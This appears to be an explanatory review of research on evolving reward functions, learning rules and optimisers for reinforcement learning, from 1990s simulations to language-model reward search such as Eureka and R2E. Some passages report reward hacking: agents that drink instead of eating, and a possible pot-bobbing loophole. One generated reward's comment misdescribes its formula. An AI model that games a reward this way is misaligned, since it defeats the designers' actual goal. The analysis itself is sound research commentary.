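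Their own results show why that check is necessary. Some of the 54,000 rewards led agents to keep both boxes open for more of the time than the best reward did, but those agents ate less because they didn't stop for meals. This is a small case of reward hacking, in which a learner raises the score it receives without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The same thing happened in the 2009 Hungry-Thirsty experiment with food and water. Some rewards kept agents free of thirst for far longer than the best one did, but the agents drank so much that they ate too little. Singh and colleagues found that the useful penalty for thirst lay in a narrow range around 0.04, and that outside this range agents did no better than if the reward had ignored thirst.

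### When the learner has the wrong picture of the world

The largest gain came from a learner with a more serious weakness. This learner is a bird on a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can't see a worm until it is on the same square, and it can't remember which corridors it has just checked. It builds a model of the world from its observations, plans the best route according to that model, and follows it.

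| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best found | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating got stuck, because its model predicted food in places where it had found food before. Moving at random worked far better. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to taking actions the bird had not recently taken in the same place, which led it to search the corridors systematically. Potential-based shaping couldn't have helped, because the behaviour has to change permanently.

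This is strong evidence for Sorg's account, but a factor of nearly 400 reflects how badly the learner fits its world more than the power of reward search. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked would need fewer than nine steps per worm on average, and could eat about 1,150 worms in the same time. The learner with the best reward ate about a third as many. So where a designer can fix the weakness itself, doing so may work better than searching for a reward to compensate for it. The case for reward search is strongest where the weakness is hard to remove, as with short lifetimes or worlds too large to model.

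The search for a better reward also doesn't have to be evolutionary. Sorg developed an algorithm that improves the reward by gradient ascent during the agent's single lifetime, adjusting it in small steps that raise performance. The extra computation at each step is proportional to what the agent already uses. In several environments, the algorithm produced better agents than the designer's own reward did. An outer search that needs thousands of lifetimes has to be judged against methods like this as well as against the original reward.

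### Inherited evaluations

David Ackley and Michael Littman let evolution produce a reward long before anyone had defined an optimal one. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), they filled a simulated world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The evaluation network scored how good the agent's current situation was with a single number, and it never changed during the agent's life. The other network chose actions. Learning made an action more likely if the evaluation rose afterwards and less likely if it fell.

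Agents reproduced when they had enough energy and died when their energy or health ran out, so an evaluation network spread by helping its owners survive and breed, without anyone scoring it. This prevents a network from winning by giving everything a perfect score, because an agent that judged every situation to be perfect would never register an improvement and would have nothing to learn from.

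Ackley and Littman compared these populations with ones that only learned, only evolved, kept fixed random weights or moved at random, and reported that learning and evolution together worked best. They also found that selection at first preserved the genes for judging plants favourably, because agents relied on them to learn to approach food. Over many generations, evolution made this learned behaviour innate, an example of the Baldwin effect. Judging plants favourably then mattered less, and the genes for it began to drift.

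The evaluation could even become wrong. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) describes an effect that Ackley and Littman called shielding, in which good innate behaviour protects a harmful evaluation network from selection because the agent acts well regardless of what it is learning. These effects appeared in runs of more than three million steps. They suggest that evolved rewards may matter only until the agent behaves well without them, and that an evolved evaluation can be a misleading guide to what the agent will do.

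The 1991 experiment was hard to check because, as Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo note, Ackley and Littman published no code, few of their settings and no statistical tests. In January 2026, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo released a complete reconstruction and ran 4,000 trials of each strategy. A trial ended when every agent had died, or after 2,000 steps. Besides neural networks, they tested agents that followed a short list of adjustable if-then rules. The table shows how many steps populations survived on average.

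| Strategy | Neural networks | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed weights | 905 | not tested |

Agents that walked at random survived for 864 steps. The ranking at the top agrees with the original, but for agents with neural networks, adding evolution to learning extended survival by only about 60 steps, or 6%. With 4,000 trials each, this difference is unlikely to be chance, but replacing the networks with rules added about 200 steps. Agents that used rules and learning alone outlived those that used networks with both learning and evolution. Evolution alone did worse than walking at random when agents used neural networks, but better when they used rules.

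We can't credit all 60 steps to evolved rewards, because agents in the combined strategy inherited their initial behaviour as well as their evaluations. A population that inherited only evaluations would separate the two effects, but Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo didn't run one. Their 2,000-step limit, however, probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because about 12% of the populations with both learning and evolution were still alive at the end, compared with 9% of those with learning alone. The limit is also a tiny fraction of the time over which Ackley and Littman observed their genetic changes. The reconstruction shows that evolved evaluations contribute little early on, but not how much they contribute in the long run.

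Ackley and Littman had also made the evaluation network's task fairly easy. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that its inputs included the agent's health and energy, the two quantities that determine which agents die and which reproduce. A network could do well simply by approving of increases in either. Batali and Grundy removed these clues by using worlds with 16 states and four actions, where an agent's input didn't indicate which features affected fitness.

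In some but not all of these worlds, agents still evolved evaluations accurate enough to guide learning, and populations of learners outperformed populations with purely innate behaviour. The successful evaluations were systematically distorted, and the distortions often helped, for example by making important features of the world easier to learn. Sorg's theory would predict this, since the best reward for a limited learner need not be an accurate measure of fitness.

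Experiments with small wheeled robots show how closely an evolved training signal can depend on its learner. *Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) describes robots that had to find an invisible target in an arena with either dark or bright walls. Bright walls reflected six times as much light, so the robots' sensors detected them from about 6 cm away instead of 1 cm, and each robot had to adjust to the walls it encountered. Each robot inherited one network that drove its wheels and another that generated training targets for the first. A training target specifies what the output should have been, so it carries more information than a reward. These robots outperformed robots that evolved without learning.

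The robots did worse when the researchers let the second network drive the wheels directly, so its outputs were not simply the right answers. When they randomised the second network, learning destroyed the abilities the robots were born with. When they kept it but randomised the driving network's initial weights, the robots never performed well. The training signal moved the driving network in a helpful direction, but only from the starting point that had evolved alongside it.

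### From small grids to team games

An exhaustive search is possible only when a reward consists of a few numbers. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) instead evolved rewards as small programs, which can take forms that nobody listed in advance. Agents learned better with the evolved rewards than with the task's natural reward. Niekum and colleagues expected such searches to be most useful when agents face many different environments, when the environment changes during an agent's life, and when lives are short. In all three cases a learner can't simply learn the best policy, which fits Sorg's explanation well.

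The best-known success is DeepMind's *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), in which a population of agents learned to play Capture the Flag, a game where two teams try to steal each other's flag. The goal is to win, but the result comes only at the end of a game, after thousands of actions. Each agent therefore learned from its own set of internal rewards for events such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent. An outer evolutionary process replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones, with strength measured by winning.

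The resulting agents won more often than strong human players and were far better than existing game-playing agents. But those comparisons measure the whole system, which also included learning settings tuned by the same evolutionary process and a new kind of memory that worked on two timescales. They show that evolved rewards can be part of a very capable system, but not how much the rewards contributed to its performance.

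Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, compared different outer scores. They used two games in which selfish behaviour ruins the group. In one, apples grow only if some agents clean a river instead of picking them. In the other, apples stop growing back if agents pick too many. Each agent received a reward for its own apples and another from a small evolved network that took into account how the other agents were doing.

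When the researchers formed groups at random and selected each agent's reward network by that agent's own success, cooperation failed. An agent that cared about the others cleaned the river while they ate the apples, so selection favoured the others. Cooperation emerged when the researchers grouped cooperative agents together or selected reward networks by the whole group's success. The learners could acquire altruistic behaviour in either case, but altruistic rewards survived only if the outer process gave them an advantage. The researchers therefore still had to decide what to select for, even though the reward itself evolved.

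*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) went furthest in removing that decision. As in Ackley and Littman's world, no fitness formula ranks the agents. They use energy to move and regain it by eating, and their energy level affects how likely they are to die or have children. Each child inherits its parent's reward function with small mutations and learns by reinforcement during its life.

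Starting from random values, the populations evolved a positive reward for food, as expected. Some evolved a slight penalty for movement, which uses energy, while others evolved a large positive reward for it, which made agents restless and wasteful. Kanagawa and Doya also compared worlds with different kinds of food and found that rewards for the less important kinds tended to be unstable. They did not aim to measure whether evolved rewards beat hand-written ones. Still, some agents survived and bred with a reward for wasted effort, which suggests that selection by birth and death can produce rewards that are good enough but well short of the optimal reward in the theory.

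## The case for evolving learning rules

A learner with an evolved reward still uses a learning rule that somebody designed. The main argument for evolving the rule as well is an analogy with image recognition. Image-recognition programs once relied on features that researchers designed by hand, such as edge detectors, until neural networks that learned their own features overtook them. Researchers still train those networks with hand-designed rules, and a search with enough computing power and practice tasks might find better ones. Metz, Harrison and colleagues draw this comparison in *VeLO* (2022), but they point out that nobody has a stock of learning tasks comparable to the images and text on the internet, and that each example in the search for a rule is an entire training run.

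### A learning rule in 35 bits

David Chalmers, now better known as a philosopher of mind, tried the idea on some of the simplest networks there are. In *The Evolution of Learning* (1990), Chalmers evolved rules for networks whose inputs connect directly to a single output. Each connection has a weight, and learning consists of changing the weights. A rule could use only four numbers: the connection's weight $w$, the activity $a$ of its input, the network's output $o$ and the correct output $t$. After each example, every weight changes by

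$$\Delta w = k_0\,(k_1 w + k_2 a + k_3 o + k_4 t + k_5 wa + k_6 wo + k_7 wt + k_8 ao + k_9 at + k_{10} ot)$$

A genome of 35 bits specifies the eleven numbers $k_0$ to $k_{10}$. Five bits encode $k_0$, which sets the overall size of the change. Three bits encode each of the others, which can be $0$, $\pm 1$, $\pm 2$ or $\pm 4$.

Chalmers scored each rule on 20 tasks. In one, the network had to report whether its fifth input was on. The network began each task with random weights, went through the examples ten times, and was then tested on the same examples. A network that learned nothing would score about 50%. The genetic algorithm ran for 1,000 generations with 40 genomes in each.

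The best rules from ten runs scored 92.3% on average. Two of them were versions of the delta rule, a standard method that researchers had used since 1960. The better of the two was

$$\Delta w = 4a(t-o)$$

The delta rule strengthens the connections from active inputs when the output is too low and weakens them when it is too high. Two other runs ended with close variants of this rule, one of which scored 98.3%, compared with 98.0% for the delta rule itself.

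Chalmers chose an encoding that he knew could express the delta rule, so the experiment couldn't show that evolution finds rules nobody would think of. But the rediscovery was more than luck, because only about one genome in 1.5 million encodes the delta rule at any strength, and a run that tried 40,000 random genomes would find it about 3% of the time.

The rules also worked on tasks that weren't used to evolve them, averaging 91.9% on ten new ones. How well they generalized depended on the number of training tasks. Rules evolved on a single task scored 89.7% on that task and 53% on new ones, barely above chance. With only one task, a rule can do well by pushing the weights towards that task's solution. As Chalmers added training tasks, scores on new tasks rose, and at about ten they caught up with scores on the training tasks.

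Chalmers did not expect evolution to find much better rules for learning from correct answers, where good rules already existed. He saw more room for discovery in reinforcement learning, where the learner receives only a reward. But he expected the encoding to become the main difficulty, because a short string of bits can express only the kinds of rule that its designer had in mind.

### A loss function as a neural network

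Two later projects applied much broader encodings to reinforcement learning. Both kept gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, but evolved the loss function, the quantity that gradient descent reduces. The loss function largely serves as the learning rule in these systems, because it determines how each experience changes the learner.

In *Evolved Policy Gradients* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2018), the loss is a small neural network. Its inputs are the learner's observations and actions over the last 512 or 1,024 steps, and how likely the policy made each action. In most of the experiments, the inputs do not include the reward. An inner run starts with a random policy and adjusts it every 32 to 128 steps to lower the loss. The outer search then measures how much reward the finished policy collects.

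No formula connects that reward to the parameters $\phi$ of the loss network, so the outer search cannot calculate how to improve them. Instead it uses evolution strategies, the same kind of search with which Frans and colleagues later evolved selection criteria. Each outer step shifts $\phi$ towards the most successful of $V$ random alterations $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_V$:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \frac{\delta}{V\sigma}\sum_{v=1}^{V} F(\phi + \sigma\epsilon_v)\,\epsilon_v$$

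Here $F$ is the average final reward of agents trained with the altered loss, $\sigma$ sets the size of the alterations, and $\delta$ sets the size of the step. With 64 alterations and four inner runs for each, one outer step requires training 256 agents, and the full search of 5,000 steps requires training 1.28 million. Since an agent learns nothing useful from a random loss network, Houthooft and colleagues mixed in a hand-designed loss at the start and phased it out over the first 500 steps.

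The researchers tested the evolved losses on simulated robots that hop, walk or reach for targets, varying the robot's body, the physics or the target between runs. New agents trained with these losses learned faster and ended with more reward than agents trained with PPO, a widely used hand-designed method. In several tasks, only the PPO agents received the reward. The evolved loss worked without it because the outer search had already built a good deal of knowledge about success in those tasks into the loss's parameters. PPO had no such preparation, was only moderately tuned, and was given small batches of experience, with which it performs poorly. The comparison is good evidence that a loss can specialise in a family of tasks, but weak evidence that it is a better learning rule in general.

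One test went slightly beyond the training tasks, in which a four-legged robot's targets had always been on its right. When the researchers put targets on its left, agents from two rival methods, one that had learned a policy and one that had learned a starting point for a policy, went the wrong way. Agents that started from scratch with the evolved loss learned to reach the new targets. The loss was less robust to longer training. When a loss had evolved in runs of 128 updates, agents' performance collapsed if they trained with it past that point. The researchers fixed this by changing the search so that its training runs began with policies from earlier runs.

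### A loss function as a graph

A neural loss is hard to inspect. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, evolved losses that a person can read. Each loss is a graph of up to 20 operations, such as adding two numbers, taking a maximum or applying a neural network. None of the operations refers to a particular task, so the same graph can train any learner that chooses from a list of actions. One such graph represents DQN, a well-known version of Q-learning that uses a neural network to estimate future reward. It computes

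$$\delta^2 = \big[Q(s,a) - Y\big]^2, \qquad Y = r + \gamma \max_b Q_{\text{targ}}(s',b)$$

where $Q_{\text{targ}}$ is an older copy of the network, which the learner treats as fixed.

The outer search kept a population of 300 graphs. It repeatedly drew 25 at random, copied the best, replaced one operation in the copy, and removed the oldest graph in the population. In 72 hours on 300 processors, it processed about 20,000 graphs. To save time, it abandoned any graph that failed at the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. About 70% of new graphs gave the same outputs as an earlier graph, so the search reused the earlier graph's score instead of testing them.

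The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that removing the oldest candidate instead of the worst protects a search from lucky scores, because a rule can last only if its copies do well when tested again. This shortcut weakens that protection, because a copy that inherits a saved score isn't tested again.

The search started from random graphs and rediscovered the DQN loss exactly when its practice tasks were pole balancing and a moon-landing game. With pole balancing alone, it found the same formula without the discount $\gamma$. As in Chalmers's experiment, more varied practice tasks produced a more general rule.

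Co-Reyes and colleagues then put DQN into the initial population, which raised the final training performance by 40%. One search of this kind, with three small grid worlds as practice tasks, produced a loss that they named DQNReg:

$$L = \delta^2 + 0.1\,Q(s,a)$$

DQNReg matched or beat DQN and an improved version, Double DQN, on almost all the control tasks and grid worlds, including ones that the search had not used. It also did well on four Atari video games, where the learner sees the screen instead of a simple grid:

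| Game | DQNReg | PPO | Double DQN | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 65,516 | 35,466 | 44,127 | 39,544 |
| Asteroids | 2,390 | 2,098 | 735 | 1,365 |
| Boxing | 100 | 95 | 92 | 88 |
| Bowling | 81 | 40 | 68 | 50 |

The scores for the three hand-designed methods come from earlier papers, and four games are a small sample of the 57 in the usual Atari benchmark. Still, this transfer involves a much larger change in task than going from targets on the right to targets on the left.

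Co-Reyes and colleagues attribute the gain to lower estimates. DQN tends to overestimate future reward, because it takes the maximum of several uncertain estimates, and the extra term pushes the estimates down. But the new rule has an even simpler description. Because the learner treats $Y$ as fixed, $0.1\,Q$ has the same gradient as $0.1\,\delta$, and

$$\delta^2 + 0.1\,\delta = (\delta + 0.05)^2 - 0.0025$$

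so DQNReg is exactly DQN with 0.05 subtracted from every reward. In a task that gives a reward only for success, the agent now loses a little at every step, which encourages it to finish quickly and, like Singh and colleagues' hungry agents, to explore. The search over learning rules had therefore arrived at something that a search over rewards could also have found, and that a designer could have tested with a one-line change.

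### A rule discovered with gradients

None of this settled whether a discovered rule could beat the best hand-designed ones. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* reported that searches with little built-in structure had not yet produced one that did. Its own search varied only one component within a family of algorithms with theoretical guarantees.

Stronger evidence came in late 2025, when *Nature* published *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. The discovered rule, DiscoRL, is a neural network that computes an agent's loss from the agent's rewards and predictions. An ordinary agent's predictions have fixed meanings, such as how much reward an action will bring. DiscoRL's agents also make predictions that have no meaning at the start, and the rule determines what they come to represent. Some turned out to predict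 large rewards, or how varied the agent's choices would soon be.

The outer search used a gradient rather than evolution. Hundreds of agents learned in parallel in different environments, but they all shared one rule, so no rules competed. The search traced the rule's effects through the agents' learning to compute a meta-gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the rule would most improve the agents' performance. Evolution strategies have to estimate such a direction by trying random changes.

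Oh and colleagues discovered one version, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the article, reports a score of 13.86, higher than that of any earlier hand-designed rule. The score is an average over the middle half of the games, on a scale that conventionally puts random play at 0 and a human player at 1. But the search had developed the rule on these same games, so the tests on other games matter more. Oh and colleagues applied Disco57 unchanged to two new collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then discovered a second version, Disco103, on all three collections together, and tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, three games not used to discover either. Across these benchmarks, DiscoRL beat the best existing methods or came close to them, and it improved as the training environments grew in number and variety. Chalmers had found the same relationship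 using between one and 20 tasks.

According to *Paper Notes*, Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 cores of Google's TPU chips, and Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048.

DiscoRL is the best evidence so far that search can find better learning rules than hand-designed ones, but it supports searching for rules more than evolving them, because its search used gradients. A weakness of gradients is that the outer search must trace effects through every step of the inner learning. Miconi (2023), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, chose evolution to avoid this, because each network learned for 20,000 time steps. Evolution set each connection's initial weight and how readily experience could change it.

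The evolved networks learned to judge whether two successive signals were the same. Miconi had excluded this task from the search, along with the opposite task of judging whether the signals differed, so the networks couldn't succeed by reversing a familiar answer. Networks with the same basic learning mechanism but no evolution hardly learned at all. It remains unclear how often evolution is the better choice. Goldie, Wang and colleagues point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) that researchers had rarely compared the different ways of searching for such rules.

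### VeLO and its re-evaluation

A far larger search, this time using evolution, produced VeLO, an optimiser, which is the part of a learning rule that turns gradients into changes in a network's weights. The usual choice is Adam, a hand-designed optimiser that scales each change according to running averages of past gradients and their squares. Its users must still choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls the overall size of the changes. Metz and colleagues wanted VeLO to work on any task without such choices.

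For each weight in the network it is training, VeLO uses a tiny neural network that takes in the gradient and its recent history and outputs a change to that weight. A larger network sets the parameters of these tiny networks, using information such as the current loss and how much of the training is complete. Metz and colleagues trained VeLO with evolution strategies on randomly generated tasks, and scored it by the loss at the end of each inner training run. They preferred evolution strategies because a slight change to an optimiser can completely change the course of training, and averaging over many random alterations smooths out these abrupt differences. The search ran for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs and used about 4,000 TPU-months.

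On 83 small test tasks, VeLO always reduced the training loss faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and on about half of them it was more than four times as fast. On more than 85% of the tasks, it also beat NAdamW, another hand-designed optimiser, even when NAdamW used the best settings found in 1,000 attempts. But these tasks resembled the ones VeLO was trained on. Metz and colleagues reported that VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on runs longer than 200,000 steps. It also did much worse than Adam at teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk.

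In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently tested VeLO on four tasks from the MLCommons benchmark: predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing medical scans, recognising images and classifying molecules. They compared it with five hand-designed optimisers at default settings and disputed three of the original claims.

VeLO's users have to specify the number of training steps in advance, although it was supposed to have no settings. When Rezk and colleagues entered the full number, VeLO reached the target training loss on the molecule task but not on the advertising task. When they entered 75% of that number, it reached the target only on the advertising task.

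VeLO also failed to find consistently better solutions. Adam reached a lower training loss on three of the four tasks, all but the molecules. Metz and colleagues had found almost the reverse, with VeLO matching or beating a tuned Adam on five of six MLCommons tasks and losing only on the molecules. This suggests that such comparisons depend heavily on how researchers set up the hand-designed optimizer.

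The third dispute was about speed. In the table, a score of 1 means an optimiser was the fastest to reach the target on every task. "Validation" refers to performance on data the network did not train on. The two remaining optimisers scored 0 throughout.

| Optimiser | Training, by time | Training, by steps | Validation, by time | Validation, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
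| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, told 75% of the steps | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The training scores clearly contradict the claim that VeLO is generally faster, but its validation scores are much better than Rezk and colleagues' conclusion suggests. VeLO reached the validation target within the time limit on three tasks, while Adam did so on one. Rezk and colleagues think this may be because VeLO reduced the training loss less effectively, which can keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. The advantage would then be a side effect of a weakness, but people who train networks usually care most about performance on new data. The re-evaluation therefore weakens the case for using 4,000 TPU-months of compute, but it doesn't show that VeLO is a worse choice than Adam. *PyLO* (2025) later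 found VeLO stable and competitive with Adam in runs of 150,000 steps, though that is far from being four times as fast.

### Smaller searches in 2026

Researchers have since improved learned optimisers with much smaller searches. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) used evolution strategies to train one in 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. They then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than the networks used to train the optimiser. The optimiser outperformed both VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

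Celo2 gains this reach because less of it is learned. Users choose the learning rate, and a fixed formula rescales every change to a standard size. Celo2 also uses a step from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimiser, that gives more influence to rarely used directions of change, and it uses AdamW for some of the weights. These parts improved its results, so the learned network is only partly responsible for Celo2 beating AdamW. Moudgil and colleagues describe Celo2 only as competitive with Muon.

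A learned optimiser can also save its users the work of tuning. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes one that took 0.87 GPU-hours to train and worked without further adjustment on larger language and vision models. On one image task, finding good settings for AdamW took 17 runs and 7.52 GPU-hours.

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, rely even more openly on human designs. (One of them, James Harrison, also worked on VeLO.) Their learned optimiser begins by imitating a hand-designed one, and the outer search gradually shifts to rewarding it for its own results. Many inner runs start from a checkpoint saved late in an earlier run, so the optimiser also learns from the later stages of training. The search takes less than seven GPU-hours.

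Searches for learned optimisers have become smaller and now rely on more hand-designed parts, the opposite of what would be expected if learned optimisers were following the path of learned features. With this approach, an improved Celo2 beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. Muon did better on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues note that hand-designed optimisers remain dominant in practice.

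## The case for having language models write and evolve reward functions

Besides hand-designed parts, a language model is another way to bring human knowledge into a search, because its training data include much code and text about robots, games and reinforcement learning. When genetic programming changes a reward program at random, most changes make it worse or stop it from running. A language model, given a task's code, can infer from a name like `object_pos` that the variable holds an object's position, and write a term that rewards a robot hand for moving towards it. Many of its proposals are still bad, but enough are sensible that a search can test far fewer candidates. One run of Eureka, the 2023 system that revived interest in evolving rewards, tests 80 rewards, while Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 for an agent in a small grid and Co-Reyes and colleagues processed about 20,000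 loss functions.

### One cycle of Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a short description of a task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot observes, but not the existing reward. Each cycle then has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python. Each returns the total reward and the value of every term in it.
2. The learning method PPO trains one policy with each reward that runs.
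3. A task score written by a person rates each policy. For opening a cabinet, for example, the score is 1 if the door has moved more than 0.39 and 0 otherwise. The reward behind the best policy wins.
4. The program lists how the task score and each of the winner's terms changed during training. GPT-4 receives this list, the winning reward and some standing advice, such as to rewrite everything if success stays near zero and to rescale or drop a term that never changes. It then writes the next 16 rewards.

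This is an evolutionary search in which the language model mutates the reward functions. For each task, Ma and colleagues did five runs of five cycles each, generating 400 reward functions in total.

Their example of a hand that turns an object shows why the cycle is needed. The first reward function added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so it rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away. A later edit replaced this with a term that grows as the fingers get closer. Other edits changed a constant from 20 to 30 and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, shows a cycle on an easier task, pressing a button. All eight reward functions ran without errors, but the policies trained on them succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time.

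Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They reported that its rewards outperformed those written by experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, since in their detailed results Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one collection and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total. The experts had the advantage that the settings of PPO had been tuned for their rewards, while Eureka had the advantage of choosing among hundreds of rewards by their task scores. With training in stages, Eureka also produced the first simulated five-fingered hand that could spin a pen rapidly.

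### Screening rewards before training

Eureka trains a policy for every reward function that runs, which is impractical when training is slow. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses less computation to search for reward functions for robots that have to cross a crowd. It keeps eight candidates and tests them in three stages.

Stage I tests rewards without any training. It takes 100 recorded scenes with ten routes each and ranks the routes by simple rules about success, progress and collisions. A reward does well if it ranks the routes in a similar order. Over ten generations, the language model mutates and combines the best rewards. Stage II trains a small policy with each reward for 8,000 steps, reports the policy's success rate, speed and distance from people to the language model, and repeats this for 16 rounds. Stage III does the same for three rounds with full training runs of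 10 million steps. One full run takes about ten times as many steps as all the Stage II runs combined.

The table shows results in per cent for simulations in which people could change their goals and differed in speed and size. CrowdNav++ uses a hand-written reward, and CARD filters a language model's rewards before training. All rows use the same kind of policy and training.

| Reward | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
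|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++ | 89.4 | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| Eureka | 86.7 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| CARD | 91.4 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| EvoNav, Stage I only | 90.1 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| EvoNav, Stages I and II | 92.9 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| EvoNav, all stages | 93.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

Stage I judges a reward by how well it agrees with a known measure, the same shortcut that left Sipper and colleagues' robots stuck behind walls. On its own it adds less than a point here. Most of the improvement in success comes from Stage II, which suggests that even very short training runs are a better guide to a reward's quality than its agreement with rules. Stage III reduces collisions further, but an increase in timeouts offsets most of that gain. Despite having fewer collisions, EvoNav's robots spent 7.7% of the time in places where people were about to walk, compared with 4.2% for CrowdNav++.

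The search used 9.2 hours of GPU time, compared with 36 for CARD. The language model's share of the bill was about 21 cents.

### Dividing the work among roles

Eureka's prompts contain only the best reward from the latest batch. If that reward is worse than the previous batch's best, the next batch still builds on it. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards found so far in a pool and gives the language model three roles. As Explorer, the model sees two rewards from the pool and has to write something different. As Guardian, it makes cautious changes to the best reward, such as rebalancing its terms. As Evolver, it combines two rewards and changes the result slightly. The model writes the first batch of 16 rewards without roles. In the second batch, it writes 12 as Explorer and two in each of the other roles. The Explorer's share then falls until it reaches zero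 in the fifth and last batch.

Across six tasks, R²E averaged 2.49 on a scale where 0 is the performance of a policy trained on the bare task score and 1 is that of a policy trained on the experts' reward. RF-Agent, which arranges earlier rewards in a search tree, averaged 2.15. REvolve, which evolves a population of rewards, averaged 1.85, and Eureka averaged 1.46. All four used the language model Qwen3-Max. R²E also had the highest average success rate on eight tasks for two robot hands.

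Much of its lead depends on shifting the balance of roles between batches. When Chang and colleagues used nearly equal numbers of each role in every batch, the score fell from 7.26 to 6.58 for Ant, a running four-legged robot, and from 23.4 to 20.7 for a robot hand. RF-Agent scored 6.72 and 20.4 on the same tasks. The size of the pool mattered too. With a pool of 16 rewards instead of five, Ant averaged 3.84, below the 4.83 from a search that stopped after the first batch. A pool that always keeps its best reward should not do worse than its first batch, so the lower score is probably due to chance in the search or the retest.

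### An evolved reward, term by term

One of R²E's tasks is to lift a pot by its two handles to a target position. Let $d_L$ and $d_R$ be the distances from the left and right hands to their handles, $d$ the distance from the pot to the target, and $v$ the pot's speed plus its rate of rotation. The first reward was

$$e^{-(d_L+d_R)} + 2e^{-10d} + 0.5e^{-2v}$$

The first term rewards the hands for being near the handles, the second rewards the pot for being near the target, and the third rewards it for being still. The resulting policy never succeeded, probably because the third term rewards the pot for being still anywhere, including on the table. If the pot is half a metre from the target, moving it 10 cm closer adds only about 0.02 to the reward per step, while lifting it at 25 cm per second subtracts about 0.2.

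The Explorer rewrote the reward over the next two rounds, and in the fourth the Guardian adjusted its constants. The total became a weighted sum of five terms, where $v_z$ is the pot's upward speed:

| Term | Weight | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| $e^{-6(d_L+d_R)}$ | 1.2 | Keeping each hand close to its handle |
| $e^{-4d}$ | 2.0 | Bringing the pot close to the target |
| $1.5\,v_z$, for speeds from 0 to 1, while the pot is over 10 cm too low | 0.8 | Lifting |
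| $e^{-3v}$, within 25 cm of the target | 1.2 | Keeping the pot still once it is nearly there |
| $e^{-5\lvert d_L-d_R\rvert}$ | 0.6 | Using both hands equally |

Moving the pot from 50 cm to 40 cm away from the target now adds about 0.13 to the reward, and lifting it at 25 cm per second adds 0.3 instead of subtracting 0.2. The reward for staying still applies only near the target.

The third term rewards raising the pot but has no matching penalty for lowering it, much like the reward that sent the simulated bicycle round in circles. An agent could therefore bob the pot up and down to collect that reward repeatedly. But the second, third and fourth terms together can give at most about 2.6 per step while the pot is that low, compared with 3.2 for holding it still at the target, so the agent would get less reward by bobbing the pot.

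In the last round, the Evolver combined this reward with another and produced the best one of the run. The new reward includes a term called an efficiency bonus, which a comment in the code describes as discouraging unnecessary hand movement after the grasp. The formula doesn't measure movement. It uses $d_L + d_R$ again, so the term is a second reward for keeping the hands near the handles. The mistake did little harm here, and a person can find it by reading the code, but it shows that the names and comments in a generated reward don't reliably describe what the reward does.

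### Letting an agent run the search

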